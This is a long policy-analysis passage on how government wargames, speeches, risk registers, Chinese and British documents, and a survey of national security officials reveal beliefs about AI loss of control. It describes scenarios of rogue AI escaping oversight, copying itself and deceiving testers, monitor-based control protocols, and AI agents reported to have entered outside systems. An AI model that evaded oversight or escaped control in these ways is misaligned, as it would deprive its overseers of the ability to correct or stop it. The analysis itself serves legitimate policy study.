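The participants' ideas are also hard to separate from the organizers'. Everyone received a background paper beforehand, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted for the published report. Citizen defense brigades and analogue backup systems appear both in their own list of policy responses and in their summary of what participants suggested. The participants may have taken these ideas from the background paper, or Cass-Beggs and da Mota may have added them to their own list after the workshop.

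In less guarded remarks, one participant said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". This suggests that the intelligence officials present didn't dismiss the subject, though it is one person's impression and covers AI risks in general. Another thought the riskiest scenarios were those in which superintelligence was "in fewest hands". It isn't clear whether the speaker meant to include a rogue system, which nobody would control.

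Some participants who discussed a superintelligence under Chinese control called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Taken literally, that makes it worse than extinction caused by a rogue AI, though they had spent the session thinking about China and were probably exaggerating. Still, the remark shows that officials can find AI terrifying for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota report the workshop's "overarching finding" that governments must prepare for a full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They say the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organizations. They didn't try to determine which future is most likely, and they chose extreme scenarios partly because others neglect them. The inclusion of a rogue superintelligence therefore doesn't show that the Privy Council Office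 expected one.

The office's role as co-host is better evidence than the text. Its staff presumably knew the agenda, and they put the office's name on it and brought in security officials. An office whose leaders found the subject ridiculous would probably have declined or asked for less extreme scenarios. But a one-day workshop takes little commitment, so co-hosting shows only that somebody in the office thought the possibility worth discussing.

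### Exercises with governments in charge

Few government exercises on AI are public, and the ones that are easy to find concern human attackers. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a half-day event that the US Army held in April 2026. In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked participants to identify existing AI tools that would help.

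The Special Competitive Studies Project, an outside group, designed the exercise, but the Army hosted it and had an obvious interest in its subject. The exercise is therefore reasonable evidence that Army leaders take AI-enabled attacks by other countries seriously. According to Breaking Defense, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, wanted agents that could respond to a breach as well as detect it. Participants also asked where AI should have the autonomy to act. That question would interest someone worried about loss of control, but participants framed it as a matter of speed, and the exercise didn't settle it.

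RAND Europe and the Canadian research institute Mila developed exercises for Germany, the Netherlands and France with help from the British government's AI Security Institute. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in each exercise. With at least 45 officials in all, the European exercises are a much better source on officials' views than "Robot Insurgency".

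Their subject was misuse, however. Criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, to launch cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so officials could no longer control it by pressuring one company. The designers drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but chose misuse as the threat rather than loss of control.

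The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had no reliable way to check the developer's account of its model. Both problems would also arise in a loss of control, so the preparations these officials requested against criminals might help against a rogue system, but the requests don't show whether the officials had one in mind.

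On July 21, 2026, members of Congress took part in an exercise against an AI opponent. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the think tank trained an agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, then had it play Beijing against a bipartisan group playing Washington. The threat in the scenario was still China. In *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes representatives weighing how to respond to Chinese attacks on US infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan.

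Officials may also have rehearsed a loss of control in secret. Militaries classify many of their wargames, and they would be especially likely to classify one that revealed weaknesses in the government's defenses against rogue AI. The shortage of public examples is therefore very weak evidence about what officials believe.

In September 2025, about 80 people from government, national security institutions, industry and elsewhere met at the US Capitol to discuss advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the meeting, says the government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for future systems and lists wargames about loss-of-control incidents among its policy options. This matches what RAND's players said, but the two sources aren't fully independent because RAND experts were at the meeting.

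### Designing an exercise to reveal beliefs

An exercise could reveal more about what players believe if the designers left the cause open and recorded which explanations each player suggested without prompting. Suppose the cranes at a large port and part of the power grid fail on the same morning, and the first evidence fits foreign hackers, a disgruntled employee, a software fault or AI agents acting on their own. The invitation describes an exercise about infrastructure, not AGI. Before anyone speaks, each player writes down the causes they think most likely.

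If an official who takes loss of control seriously has a 50 percent chance of listing rogue agents, and one who doesn't has a 10 percent chance, the likelihood ratio is 5. A reader who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the official took loss of control seriously would raise that to 68 percent if the official listed rogue agents, and lower it to 19 percent if not. The answer would be weaker evidence if the official had been invited to an AGI exercise, because even skeptics could guess what the organizers had in mind. If the invitation raised the chances of listing rogue agents to 70 and 40 percent, the same answer would move the reader from 30 percent to only 43 percent.

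Private answers matter because a group can bring up a topic that none of its members takes seriously. If none of ten players takes loss of control seriously but each has an independent 10 percent chance of bringing it up, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will. A note that "participants considered a rogue AI" would then be almost no evidence of what most of them thought.

Designers could also give each player an imaginary budget to divide among defenses against China, criminals, faults and rogue agents. In "Robot Insurgency", players could ask for everything, so their requests don't show what they would give up. Players lose nothing real by spending imaginary money, and officials might divide it evenly out of politeness, but an uneven split would at least show how they rank the threats.

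The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for using experimental wargames to gather evidence about behavior. In these, researchers randomly assign groups to versions of a game that differ in one respect. In the port scenario, for example, half the groups might learn that an AI company had recently lost track of one of its agents. If officials in those groups became much more inclined to suspect AI, they evidently found loss of control believable once they had a reason to consider it. If they continued to blame China, that would suggest they did not find it believable, or simply that they had stronger reasons to suspect China.

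This would require a fixed script and far more officials than RAND had. If 6 of 17 officials named rogue agents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar officials who would do so would be about 17 to 59 percent. Even that range assumes that the officials were randomly sampled and hadn't influenced one another.

An open-ended design would have suited RAND's own purpose badly, because the exercise might have ended without anyone guessing that AI agents were responsible, and RAND would then have learned nothing about how players would fight them. A small change could serve both aims. The facilitator could collect written guesses about the cause at the end of the first turn, before revealing the answer, and RAND could publish the officials' guesses separately from the analysts'.

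## Reading documents from Britain, China and other governments

Players in a wargame discuss rogue AI because the scenario includes it, but Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, chose to raise it in a public speech in October 2025. Chinese officials have also published warnings about AI escaping control, some of them blunter than anything in the American directives. British and Chinese texts come from different systems than the American ones, however, so similar words can be evidence of different things.

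### An intelligence chief's own words

In his annual speech on threats to Britain in October 2025, MI5 head Ken McCallum said the agency needed to "scope out" possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He added that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The House of Lords Library reproduces the passage.

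The passage counts as describing systems with goals of their own, because an ordinary fault doesn't evade oversight. It is at the second level of engagement, stating that the threat is possible, because it uses the words "potential" and "may". McCallum also said people would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about how to defend the country against the threat, which is a small step toward planning.

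The speech is unusually clear evidence of McCallum's own view. He spoke in the first person, whereas Tulsi Gabbard told Congress that she was conveying her agencies' assessment, not her own opinions. He called himself a tech optimist, said he wasn't forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios, and said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype. Other officials presumably cleared the speech, but he expected some of his audience to find the topic silly, so he had little reason to raise it if he only wanted to please them.

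Suppose McCallum, the head of MI5, had a 30 percent chance of including such a passage if he took loss of control seriously, and a 5 percent chance if he didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 6, so a reader who had put the chance that he takes it seriously at 30 percent would raise it to 72 percent. That estimate covers McCallum and perhaps his closest advisers, not the thousands of people who work for him.

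Officials can also take a threat seriously without ranking it highly. The introduction to *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) describes near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from other states, and doesn't mention AI. McCallum did say "we're on the case", but he spoke of scoping out the risk, which means finding out how big it is before tackling it. The Independent (2025) went further, reporting that British spies had "begun work on tackling" rogue AI.

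The MI5 chief returned to the subject on October 13, 2026. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said history had given people no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) separates this from his remarks on misuse and summarizes it as AI presenting a risk in itself. His greatest worry about misuse was that terrorists might develop bioweapons.

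CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) describes AI as something that helps hackers, terrorists and hostile states, and leaves out the remark about a smarter actor. On its own, the article would support the view that intelligence agencies see AI only as something that makes older threats worse. It is therefore worth finding the full text of a speech before deciding what the speaker left out.

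The second speech is weaker evidence than the first. A speaker who has raised a subject once is likely to return to it, and AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer, which gave even a skeptic a reason to mention it. If McCallum had a 70 percent chance of returning to the subject as a believer and a 50 percent chance as a skeptic, the reader's estimate that he is a believer would rise from 72 percent to about 78 percent. Giving the second speech the same likelihood ratio as the first, 6, would raise the estimate to 94 percent.

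McCallum also had a reason to describe AI vividly in 2026, because he was announcing a new AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5. Constantin reports that the centre would bring in specialists from the police, cybersecurity and AI testing bodies. But McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities", which makes it seem less likely that he was trying to frighten people into funding it.

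The center may make British views harder to read in future. According to Politico Europe, which Constantin cites, McCallum wanted it to give government "a single version of the truth" where departments might otherwise offer competing views. That should help ministers, but outsiders would see only the agreed version. A disagreement over rogue AI between MI5 and the cyber agency, for example, might never become public.

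### Risks, threats and the defense reviews

British officials have sometimes defined "threat" in a way that excludes most AI accidents. An older UK government paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". By that definition, an AI system that escaped because of a badly chosen goal would be a risk, but it would count as a threat only if software can have malicious intent. McCallum's 2025 comment that AI might never "mean" harm seems to address this problem. In 2026 he went further and called AI an "actor".

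A list of threats drawn up under this definition could omit loss of control even if everyone involved was worried about it. The same paper also excludes military risks, so a reader can't use it to judge what defense officials thought.

Britain published two major defense and security texts in June 2025. The Strategic Defence Review treats AI mainly as something the armed forces should adopt, and calls for conventional forces to make greater use of autonomy. Outside reviewers led the work, as with a commissioned report, but the government accepted all of their recommendations. The review is therefore much better evidence of official policy than the Gladstone or RAND studies, whose sponsors did not accept any recommendations.

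The National Security Strategy followed on June 24. According to techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025), it brings together the defense review, a security review, the resilience strategy, an audit of relations with China and several other pieces of work. Getting everyone involved to approve the wording is especially hard for a document that combines so much, so the lack of a blunt sentence about AI escaping control would be only weak evidence of what officials think.

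The plainest British warnings come from MI5, the AI Security Institute and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, rather than from the Ministry of Defence. Soldiers may be less worried than spies, but the pattern also fits how the work is divided. MI5 deals with dangers inside Britain and the institute tests AI models, while the Ministry of Defence mostly treats AI as equipment.

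### Where the risk register puts AI

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the British text most likely to estimate the probability of loss of control. It is the public version of a government assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and it estimates how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. An entry for loss of control would therefore reach the third level of engagement, which none of the American texts reached.

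In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government kept all risks under review, and pointed out that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The register concentrates on acute risks, while the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks. Its contents page groups AI with cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies, and lists climate change and the aging of the population in other groups.

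Listing AI only as a chronic risk fits passive loss of control, which builds up gradually, better than it fits an AI agent copying itself out of a data center, which would be an emergency. The listing suggests that officials did not then have an agreed emergency scenario for such an escape, or at least not one they were ready to publish. The classified assessment may have included one, so the listing is fairly weak evidence that officials considered an escape unlikely.

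The government updated the register in July 2026, adding seven risks. Defence Online (2026) mentions interference in Britain's democratic process and a range of cyber threats among them. It treats AI as a tool that makes cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new entry in which a water company loses "visibility and control" of its systems, with months of disruption and possible deaths. A keyword search would wrongly flag this as AI loss of control, because the cause is a malicious actor who breaks in and installs destructive software. The entry belongs with passages about hostile hackers, even though the company's engineers would face many of the same problems if an AI agent had done it.

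### The AI Security Institute and the Cabinet Office

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is explicit about loss of control, while the defense texts are ambiguous. In a recruitment notice, AISI assigns its safeguards team to counter misuse and its control and alignment teams "to counter loss of control". According to the House of Lords Library, the control team designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining the people in charge of them. For example, one AI monitors another and passes suspicious behavior to a human auditor. This is the narrow sense in which AI safety researchers use "control", a term the American AI Action Plan left undefined.

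Britain launched the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a different government renamed it in February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks with security implications. The recruitment notice came out the following month, so the teams working on loss of control survived the renaming, even though the new name alone might have suggested that ministers had lost interest in the subject.

The institute is a research body under a civilian department. Its remit shows what British ministers and AI researchers think is worth studying, but it is only indirect evidence of the intelligence agencies' views. McCallum's decision to name the institute as a partner and draw on its staff for his new center is a stronger link to the agencies.

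The British government also commissioned the RAND report on emergency preparedness by Somani and colleagues. The question the government asked is better evidence of officials' views than the report's answer. In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON whether people could build enough control into AI agents. Some nine years later, Britain asked how to detect, escalate and contain a loss of control, which officials would have little reason to ask unless they thought one might happen. As with the State Department's contract, however, this reflects the views of whichever officials ordered the work, and they may not have included intelligence officials.

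Ministers were more guarded. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". He attributed the belief to experts and said for himself only that the issue deserved attention.

By October 12, 2026, the British government was using firmer language. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names "AI loss of control risk", which it describes as autonomous systems evading human oversight. It says the government will explore covering this risk through a bill on cybersecurity for essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and will look at how companies could report near misses. Officials were already working out how to respond to AI agent incidents, which might spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are used to.

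The statement only just reaches the fourth level of engagement. Officials were preparing for a named danger, but most of the verbs are "explore", "consider" and "look at". It is still the best British text for judging the security agencies' views, because it mentions AI evading its overseers and was issued jointly by the Cabinet Office, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

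Narayan told AI companies not to release a system if they could not "adequately control the risks". This warning does not count as evidence of concern about AI loss of control, because it would apply equally to a model that follows a bioterrorist's instructions.

The British texts also share wording. The phrase "evade human oversight" appears in McCallum's 2025 speech, in a question quoting that speech that Lord Fairfax put down for debate in the House of Lords in January 2026, and in the Cabinet Office's statement. McCallum's second speech came one day after that statement, and both rely on the same expert bodies. The texts are best read as one idea that spread through government and became more detailed. The preparation for AI agents is new evidence, but the repeated phrase adds almost nothing.

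### "Controllable" in Chinese policy

In its published documents, China's government has described loss of control more vividly than Britain's or America's. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, said that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. Under the rule for ambiguous passages, this is plainly about systems with their own goals. Version 2.0, released a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

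The framework came out under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a state agency and a Communist Party office. The agency regulates the internet and is responsible for censorship. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. It shows what the regulator and its technical experts were willing to put in writing, but the army and the Ministry of State Security may have different views.

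Other Chinese texts usually express the idea with the word "controllable", which has several meanings in Chinese policy:

| Chinese term | Usual translation | What it usually refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *zizhu kekong* | independent and controllable | technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off |
| *anquan kekong* | secure and controllable | products and data that the state can supervise |
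| *shikong* | loss of control | anything that gets out of hand, including AI |

The first is close to the supplier clause in NSPM-11, the American memorandum of June 2026. The second is harder to interpret because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who promises AI that is *anquan* might mean that it won't deceive its operators, that hackers can't break into it, or that it won't say anything forbidden about the Communist Party.

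Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A chatbot that criticizes the party leadership is misaligned in the literal sense, because it acts in a way its developers did not intend. The regulator may well call it uncontrolled, but the company can switch it off, so this isn't loss of control. A text that calls for controllable AI could therefore be only about such chatbots.

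In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Once the leader has used a phrase, officials further down have good reason to repeat it, whatever they think. If it appears in 50 later plans, those plans are evidence of one decision, Xi's choice to use it. An official who departed from the phrase, for instance by adding AI deception or self-copying to an emergency plan, would provide much better evidence of what officials think.

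NSPM-11 also asks for reliable and controllable systems, but the shared words don't show that the two leaders share a worry about rogue AI.

The type of publication matters too. The State Council Information Office, which explains Chinese policy to the public and to foreigners, published the May 2025 national security white paper. Like an American national security strategy, such a paper is written with foreign readers in mind. Signed essays in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, have a more professional audience and sometimes discuss problems that no order has addressed. They show what officers are allowed to say in public, but not necessarily what the high command believes.

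### Sincerity and diplomacy

Outsiders disagree about whether to believe Chinese warnings. Those who do can point out that the warnings appear in technical guidance as well as speeches, and that Chinese leaders have a practical motive to mean them. A party that works so hard to control society would presumably hate to lose control of AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to the brakes on a car, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. Like Jake Sullivan's argument about railroads, this gives a country a reason to pursue safety for its own benefit.

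Skeptics read China's warnings about AI as diplomacy. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and talking about shared dangers helps it present itself as the responsible power and argue that the United States should stop restricting China's access to technology. China gives up nothing by issuing warnings in that setting, and they might even slow American companies if Western governments acted on them and Beijing did not.

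Both sides could be right, because a government can exploit a fear it really has. Robert Jervis distinguishes signals, such as these warnings, from indices, which are hard to fake. China already makes companies submit many AI services for assessment before offering them to the public, which burdens an industry it wants to succeed. But the assessments largely concern forbidden content, so they are strong evidence that officials fear politically unreliable AI but weak evidence that they fear AI escaping human control. The skeptics' case would be much weaker if regulators delayed an important Chinese model because it had deceived its testers.

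### How Fudan University read the American memorandum

Chinese scholars face the same difficulties in interpreting American texts. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) came out in English less than three weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11. It presents the memorandum as part of an effort to increase the state's power over AI companies. In its account, the administration first dismantled Biden's rules, then steered computing power and data toward national goals, and finally intervened directly in how companies sell and restrict their models.

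The analysis quotes the requirement for steerable and controllable systems in a single sentence. It then turns to the ban on outsiders disabling the government's AI, introducing it with the words "more critically". Its main focus is Washington's control over its suppliers. Chinese readers used to the phrase "independent and controllable" would find the ban very familiar.

Where Chinese and American experts agree about the memorandum, it is partly because they rely on the same sources. Fudan University cites the Council on Foreign Relations for the link between the clause and the Anthropic dispute, and Michael Horowitz for the continuity with Biden's policy.

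The analysis questions American sincerity in the same way that Western skeptics question China's. It argues that NSPM-11 draws red lines without specifying whether Congress, the courts or the president has authority over them, and concludes that they are "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment". It also distinguishes between US agencies, noting that the Commerce Department worried about advanced models leaking abroad while the National Security Agency wanted to keep using one for cyber operations.

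Its main concern about military AI is that people will trust it too much. If commanders believe a model's output without checking it against other systems, they could mistake a minor clash for the start of an attack, and faster processing would leave them less time to notice the error. Rivals know little about how closely humans supervise the other side's systems, and they have no established channel for reporting an AI incident. Such excessive trust is close to passive loss of control and doesn't require an AI with its own goals.

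RAND's players wanted a back channel to Beijing in case of a rogue AI, and Fudan University's analysis recommends crisis channels in case of a misreading. Officials could set up the same telephone line for either reason. The analysis also argues that governance should cover how states use AI, and not only whether companies' models are safe, a focus that suits China because it draws attention to the Pentagon. However, a Chinese university's English-language analysis of American policy is an uncertain guide to what Chinese generals think.

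### Texts that several governments agreed

After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government issued its own statement, but they negotiated the sentence on nuclear weapons together, so it counts as one piece of evidence about officials' views.

Neither government gave misalignment as the reason. The much older fear of a false alarm would explain the sentence just as well, as it would the American rule on launch decisions. The sentence repeated a commitment Washington had made in 2022, but it was newer for Beijing, which had been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces at all. It is therefore probably better evidence of Chinese views than of American ones. Even so, it shows only that Chinese leaders were willing to rule out something they may never have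 planned to do.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning in June 2026 about AI and cyberattacks. That subject falls under misuse, and such a warning would be relevant to loss of control only where it described AI systems attacking without anyone's instructions. Agencies from all five countries also have to accept everything in a joint text.

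The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is older than both and is the joint text that most clearly covers misalignment. Governments including those of the United States, Britain and China warned in it of substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. The declaration separates misuse from misalignment, which few defense documents do, and calls for urgent work to understand both. China's signature shows that its government would accept that language in an international statement, though its representative at Bletchley was a vice minister of science and technology rather than a security official.

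## Checking the documents against what officials say when surveyed

An anonymous survey can come closer to showing what individual officials think than a declaration signed by many governments. In a survey published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 111 American national security practitioners how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent. Public American directives and threat assessments give no probability for loss of control.

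### Who answered

The institute recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026, a response rate of about 32 percent. Sixteen answered in interviews and the rest online. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and respondents could claim $150.

Eighty-seven percent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior directors from the National Security Council staff. Of those with government experience, 47 percent had worked in the defense department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent (only about 20 people) in the intelligence agencies. Another 17 percent had worked in or for Congress, which is outside the national security establishment.

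This is still a much better sample of officials than the 17 who played "Robot Insurgency". Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said at the launch that her organization had found this group very hard to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The published results combine current and former officials, which is their main weakness for judging current opinion.

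### What they said about losing control

| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years | a majority said below 1% |
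| Catastrophe risk that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The Institute for Security and Technology misreported the first result in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which states that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In fact, the median respondent gave this a 33 percent probability, and so thought it was twice as likely not to happen as to happen. Tkeshelashvili was even less accurate at the launch, saying respondents were "very confident" it would happen. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, described the result more accurately by counting the people who gave a probability of 10 percent or more. Cybersecurity Dive led instead with slow responses and weak legal frameworks,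 the gaps in America's defenses that respondents named most often.

The institute also publicized the finding that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave a usable answer to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. Together, the first two groups are about 34 people, which is 61 percent of the 56 but only 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. According to a caption in the report's appendix, most experts put the risk above their own threshold, but only 45 percent of the 56 did.

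More importantly, this finding isn't specifically about loss of control. Terrorists could use AI to design a virus that kills 10 million people, and the AI would have done exactly what they asked. Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of such an attack.

### Why misuse still came first

Respondents also ranked the top three AI threats to US national security. Seventy-two percent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems tied for third at 39 percent with humans gradually ceding agency to AI, which is close to passive loss of control.

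This ranking is compatible with a median estimate of 33 percent for AI operating outside human control. An official might think there is a 33 percent chance of that by 2036, and a 90 percent chance that a hostile state or terrorist group will use AI in a serious attack before then. She would rank misuse first and still hold her other estimate. Disinformation and insecure AI systems might take the other two places on her list because they are already causing trouble.

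The ranking question may also have favored misuse. Many officials use "threat" to mean people with hostile intent, as an older British government paper did explicitly. All respondents saw the options in the same order, which can raise the rankings of options near the top.

In the section on warfare, respondents ranked highest the risk that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could manage. The 42 people who answered the nuclear questions worried most about wrong AI recommendations and about operators trusting them under time pressure. None of these risks requires an AI with its own goals. Ninety-six percent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which has been stated US policy since 2022. The survey and the official documents largely agree on these subjects.

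### What "outside human control" could mean

The survey report describes the key question as the probability of "AI operating outside human control within ten years", but the press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". The press release's wording is close to the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The survey report's wording could also include an agent that leaves its test environment for a few hours before someone shuts it down. The survey report's three appendices don't include the questionnaire, so readers can't easily check which wording respondents saw.

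The event the survey asked about can be read loosely enough to include what AI agents did that summer, when they entered outside systems within weeks of the survey's closing. Under the strictest reading, it would be among the worst disasters in history.

The answers suggest that many respondents took loss of control to mean something milder than a disaster. The institute reports that 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050, so the median estimate was below 5 percent, compared with 33 percent for loss of control. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would therefore think that at most about 15 percent of losses of control (5 divided by 33) would kill more than 10 million people, even if nothing else could cause a catastrophe. This is a rough guide, because the respondents in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other.

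Answers to the control question may also have clustered at both ends of the scale because respondents read the question differently. Someone who imagined a permanent takeover might say 10 percent, and someone who imagined a misbehaving agent might say 80 percent, even if they agreed about the technology. Respondents could also have disagreed about the technology. In either case, few of them seem to have held the median view.

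Respondents described loss of control in several ways in their written comments. A few described human oversight slowly eroding, and one worried about "what human skills atrophied" as people handed work to AI. Others wrote about systems with misaligned objectives. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the people who raised these issues "a smaller but insistent group". Far more respondents gave loss of control a double-digit probability when asked than raised it unprompted.

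The survey also asked the 42 people who completed its cybersecurity section how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, and 28 percent were somewhat confident. About 11 people, or 26 percent, were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48 percent, said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. These answers are better evidence about active loss of control than the 33 percent figure because the question described a particular failure, but the group is small and mostly made up of cybersecurity experts. The report's summary gives these percentages without mentioning that only 42 people answered.

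### How self-selection could move the median

In the survey's foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the sample size was meant to prevent too much bias in either direction. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias that results if worried people are more likely to answer.

Suppose that people who would give a probability of 33 percent or more were twice as likely to complete the survey as everyone else. About half of the respondents gave such an answer, so the 350 invitations would divide up like this:

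| What they would answer | Invited | Responded | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 percent or more | 117 | 56 | 48% |
| Less than 33 percent | 233 | 55 | 24% |
| Total | 350 | 111 | 32% |

If worried people were twice as likely as others to respond to the survey, only a third of the 350 people invited would answer 33 percent or higher, compared with half of the respondents. To estimate the median for all 350, each answer below 33 percent has to count twice. This gives a median of about 24 percent, halfway between the survey's lower quartile (15 percent) and its median (33 percent), if answers are evenly spread between those two points. If worried people were three times as likely to respond, the estimate would be about 21 percent.

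In this simple model, the median can't fall below 15 percent however much response rates differ, because everyone who would answer less than 33 percent is equally likely to take part. But it seems plausible that people who thought the chance was close to zero were the least likely to spend 40 minutes on the subject, in which case the median could be below 15 percent.

The calculation also covers only people the institute invited. More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, leaving about seven who hadn't. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue and share the institute's interests. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence about officials who work on AI, but almost no evidence about those who don't, such as an admiral or a Russia analyst. They might give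 lower numbers because they have never considered the problem, or higher ones because they know it only from films.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *AI Risk Barometer*, describes the two organizations as partners and lists "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" as one of the project's subjects. Respondents who looked up the project before replying would have known what interested its organizers. Two of the survey's authors had also written the institute's February paper on loss of control.

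The institute says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and there is no sign that anyone altered the answers. The funder's interests probably had more influence on which questions the survey asked and who wanted to answer them.

Some of the other answers suggest that the respondents were not mostly AI safety campaigners. Asked to weigh speed against safety in AI development, 38 percent chose a balance, 32 percent favored safety and 29 percent favored speed. Campaigners would presumably have favored safety much more often. Twenty respondents thought that AI would never go from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, and several considered both concepts useless for policy.

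### Other surveys

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data on how the national security community views these questions. The nearest comparisons involve different people or different questions. For example, EY (2026) surveyed 200 federal officials who make or influence IT decisions, but organized the results around AI adoption, barriers to adoption, and oversight.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, from July 2026, reports that more than 70 percent of the foreign policy experts surveyed said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change in how governments manage AI. This doesn't show that they expect an accident, since they could consider one unlikely and still believe that nothing less would move governments. It also isn't clear that they meant loss of control. Their top concerns included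 job losses, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over their regulators.

Surveys of AI specialists are more useful for interpreting the numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes, which included financial losses and harms such as lost privacy as well as deaths. People who study risk evidently give double-digit probabilities fairly readily when the outcome is broadly defined, so it is less striking that 87 percent of the national security respondents gave at least 10 percent for AI operating outside human control.

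AI researchers and the national security respondents in the institute's survey both seem to worry more about control than about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, a much larger sample than the institute's, to find out whether public debate reflected their opinions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent stressed existential risk, although more were worried about controlling or aligning future systems. This need not contradict the institute's survey, in which most respondents also put the probability of extinction below 1 percent.

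### Former officials on the record

Named officials rarely give a probability. Neither Jake Sullivan nor MI5's Ken McCallum gave one for loss of control.

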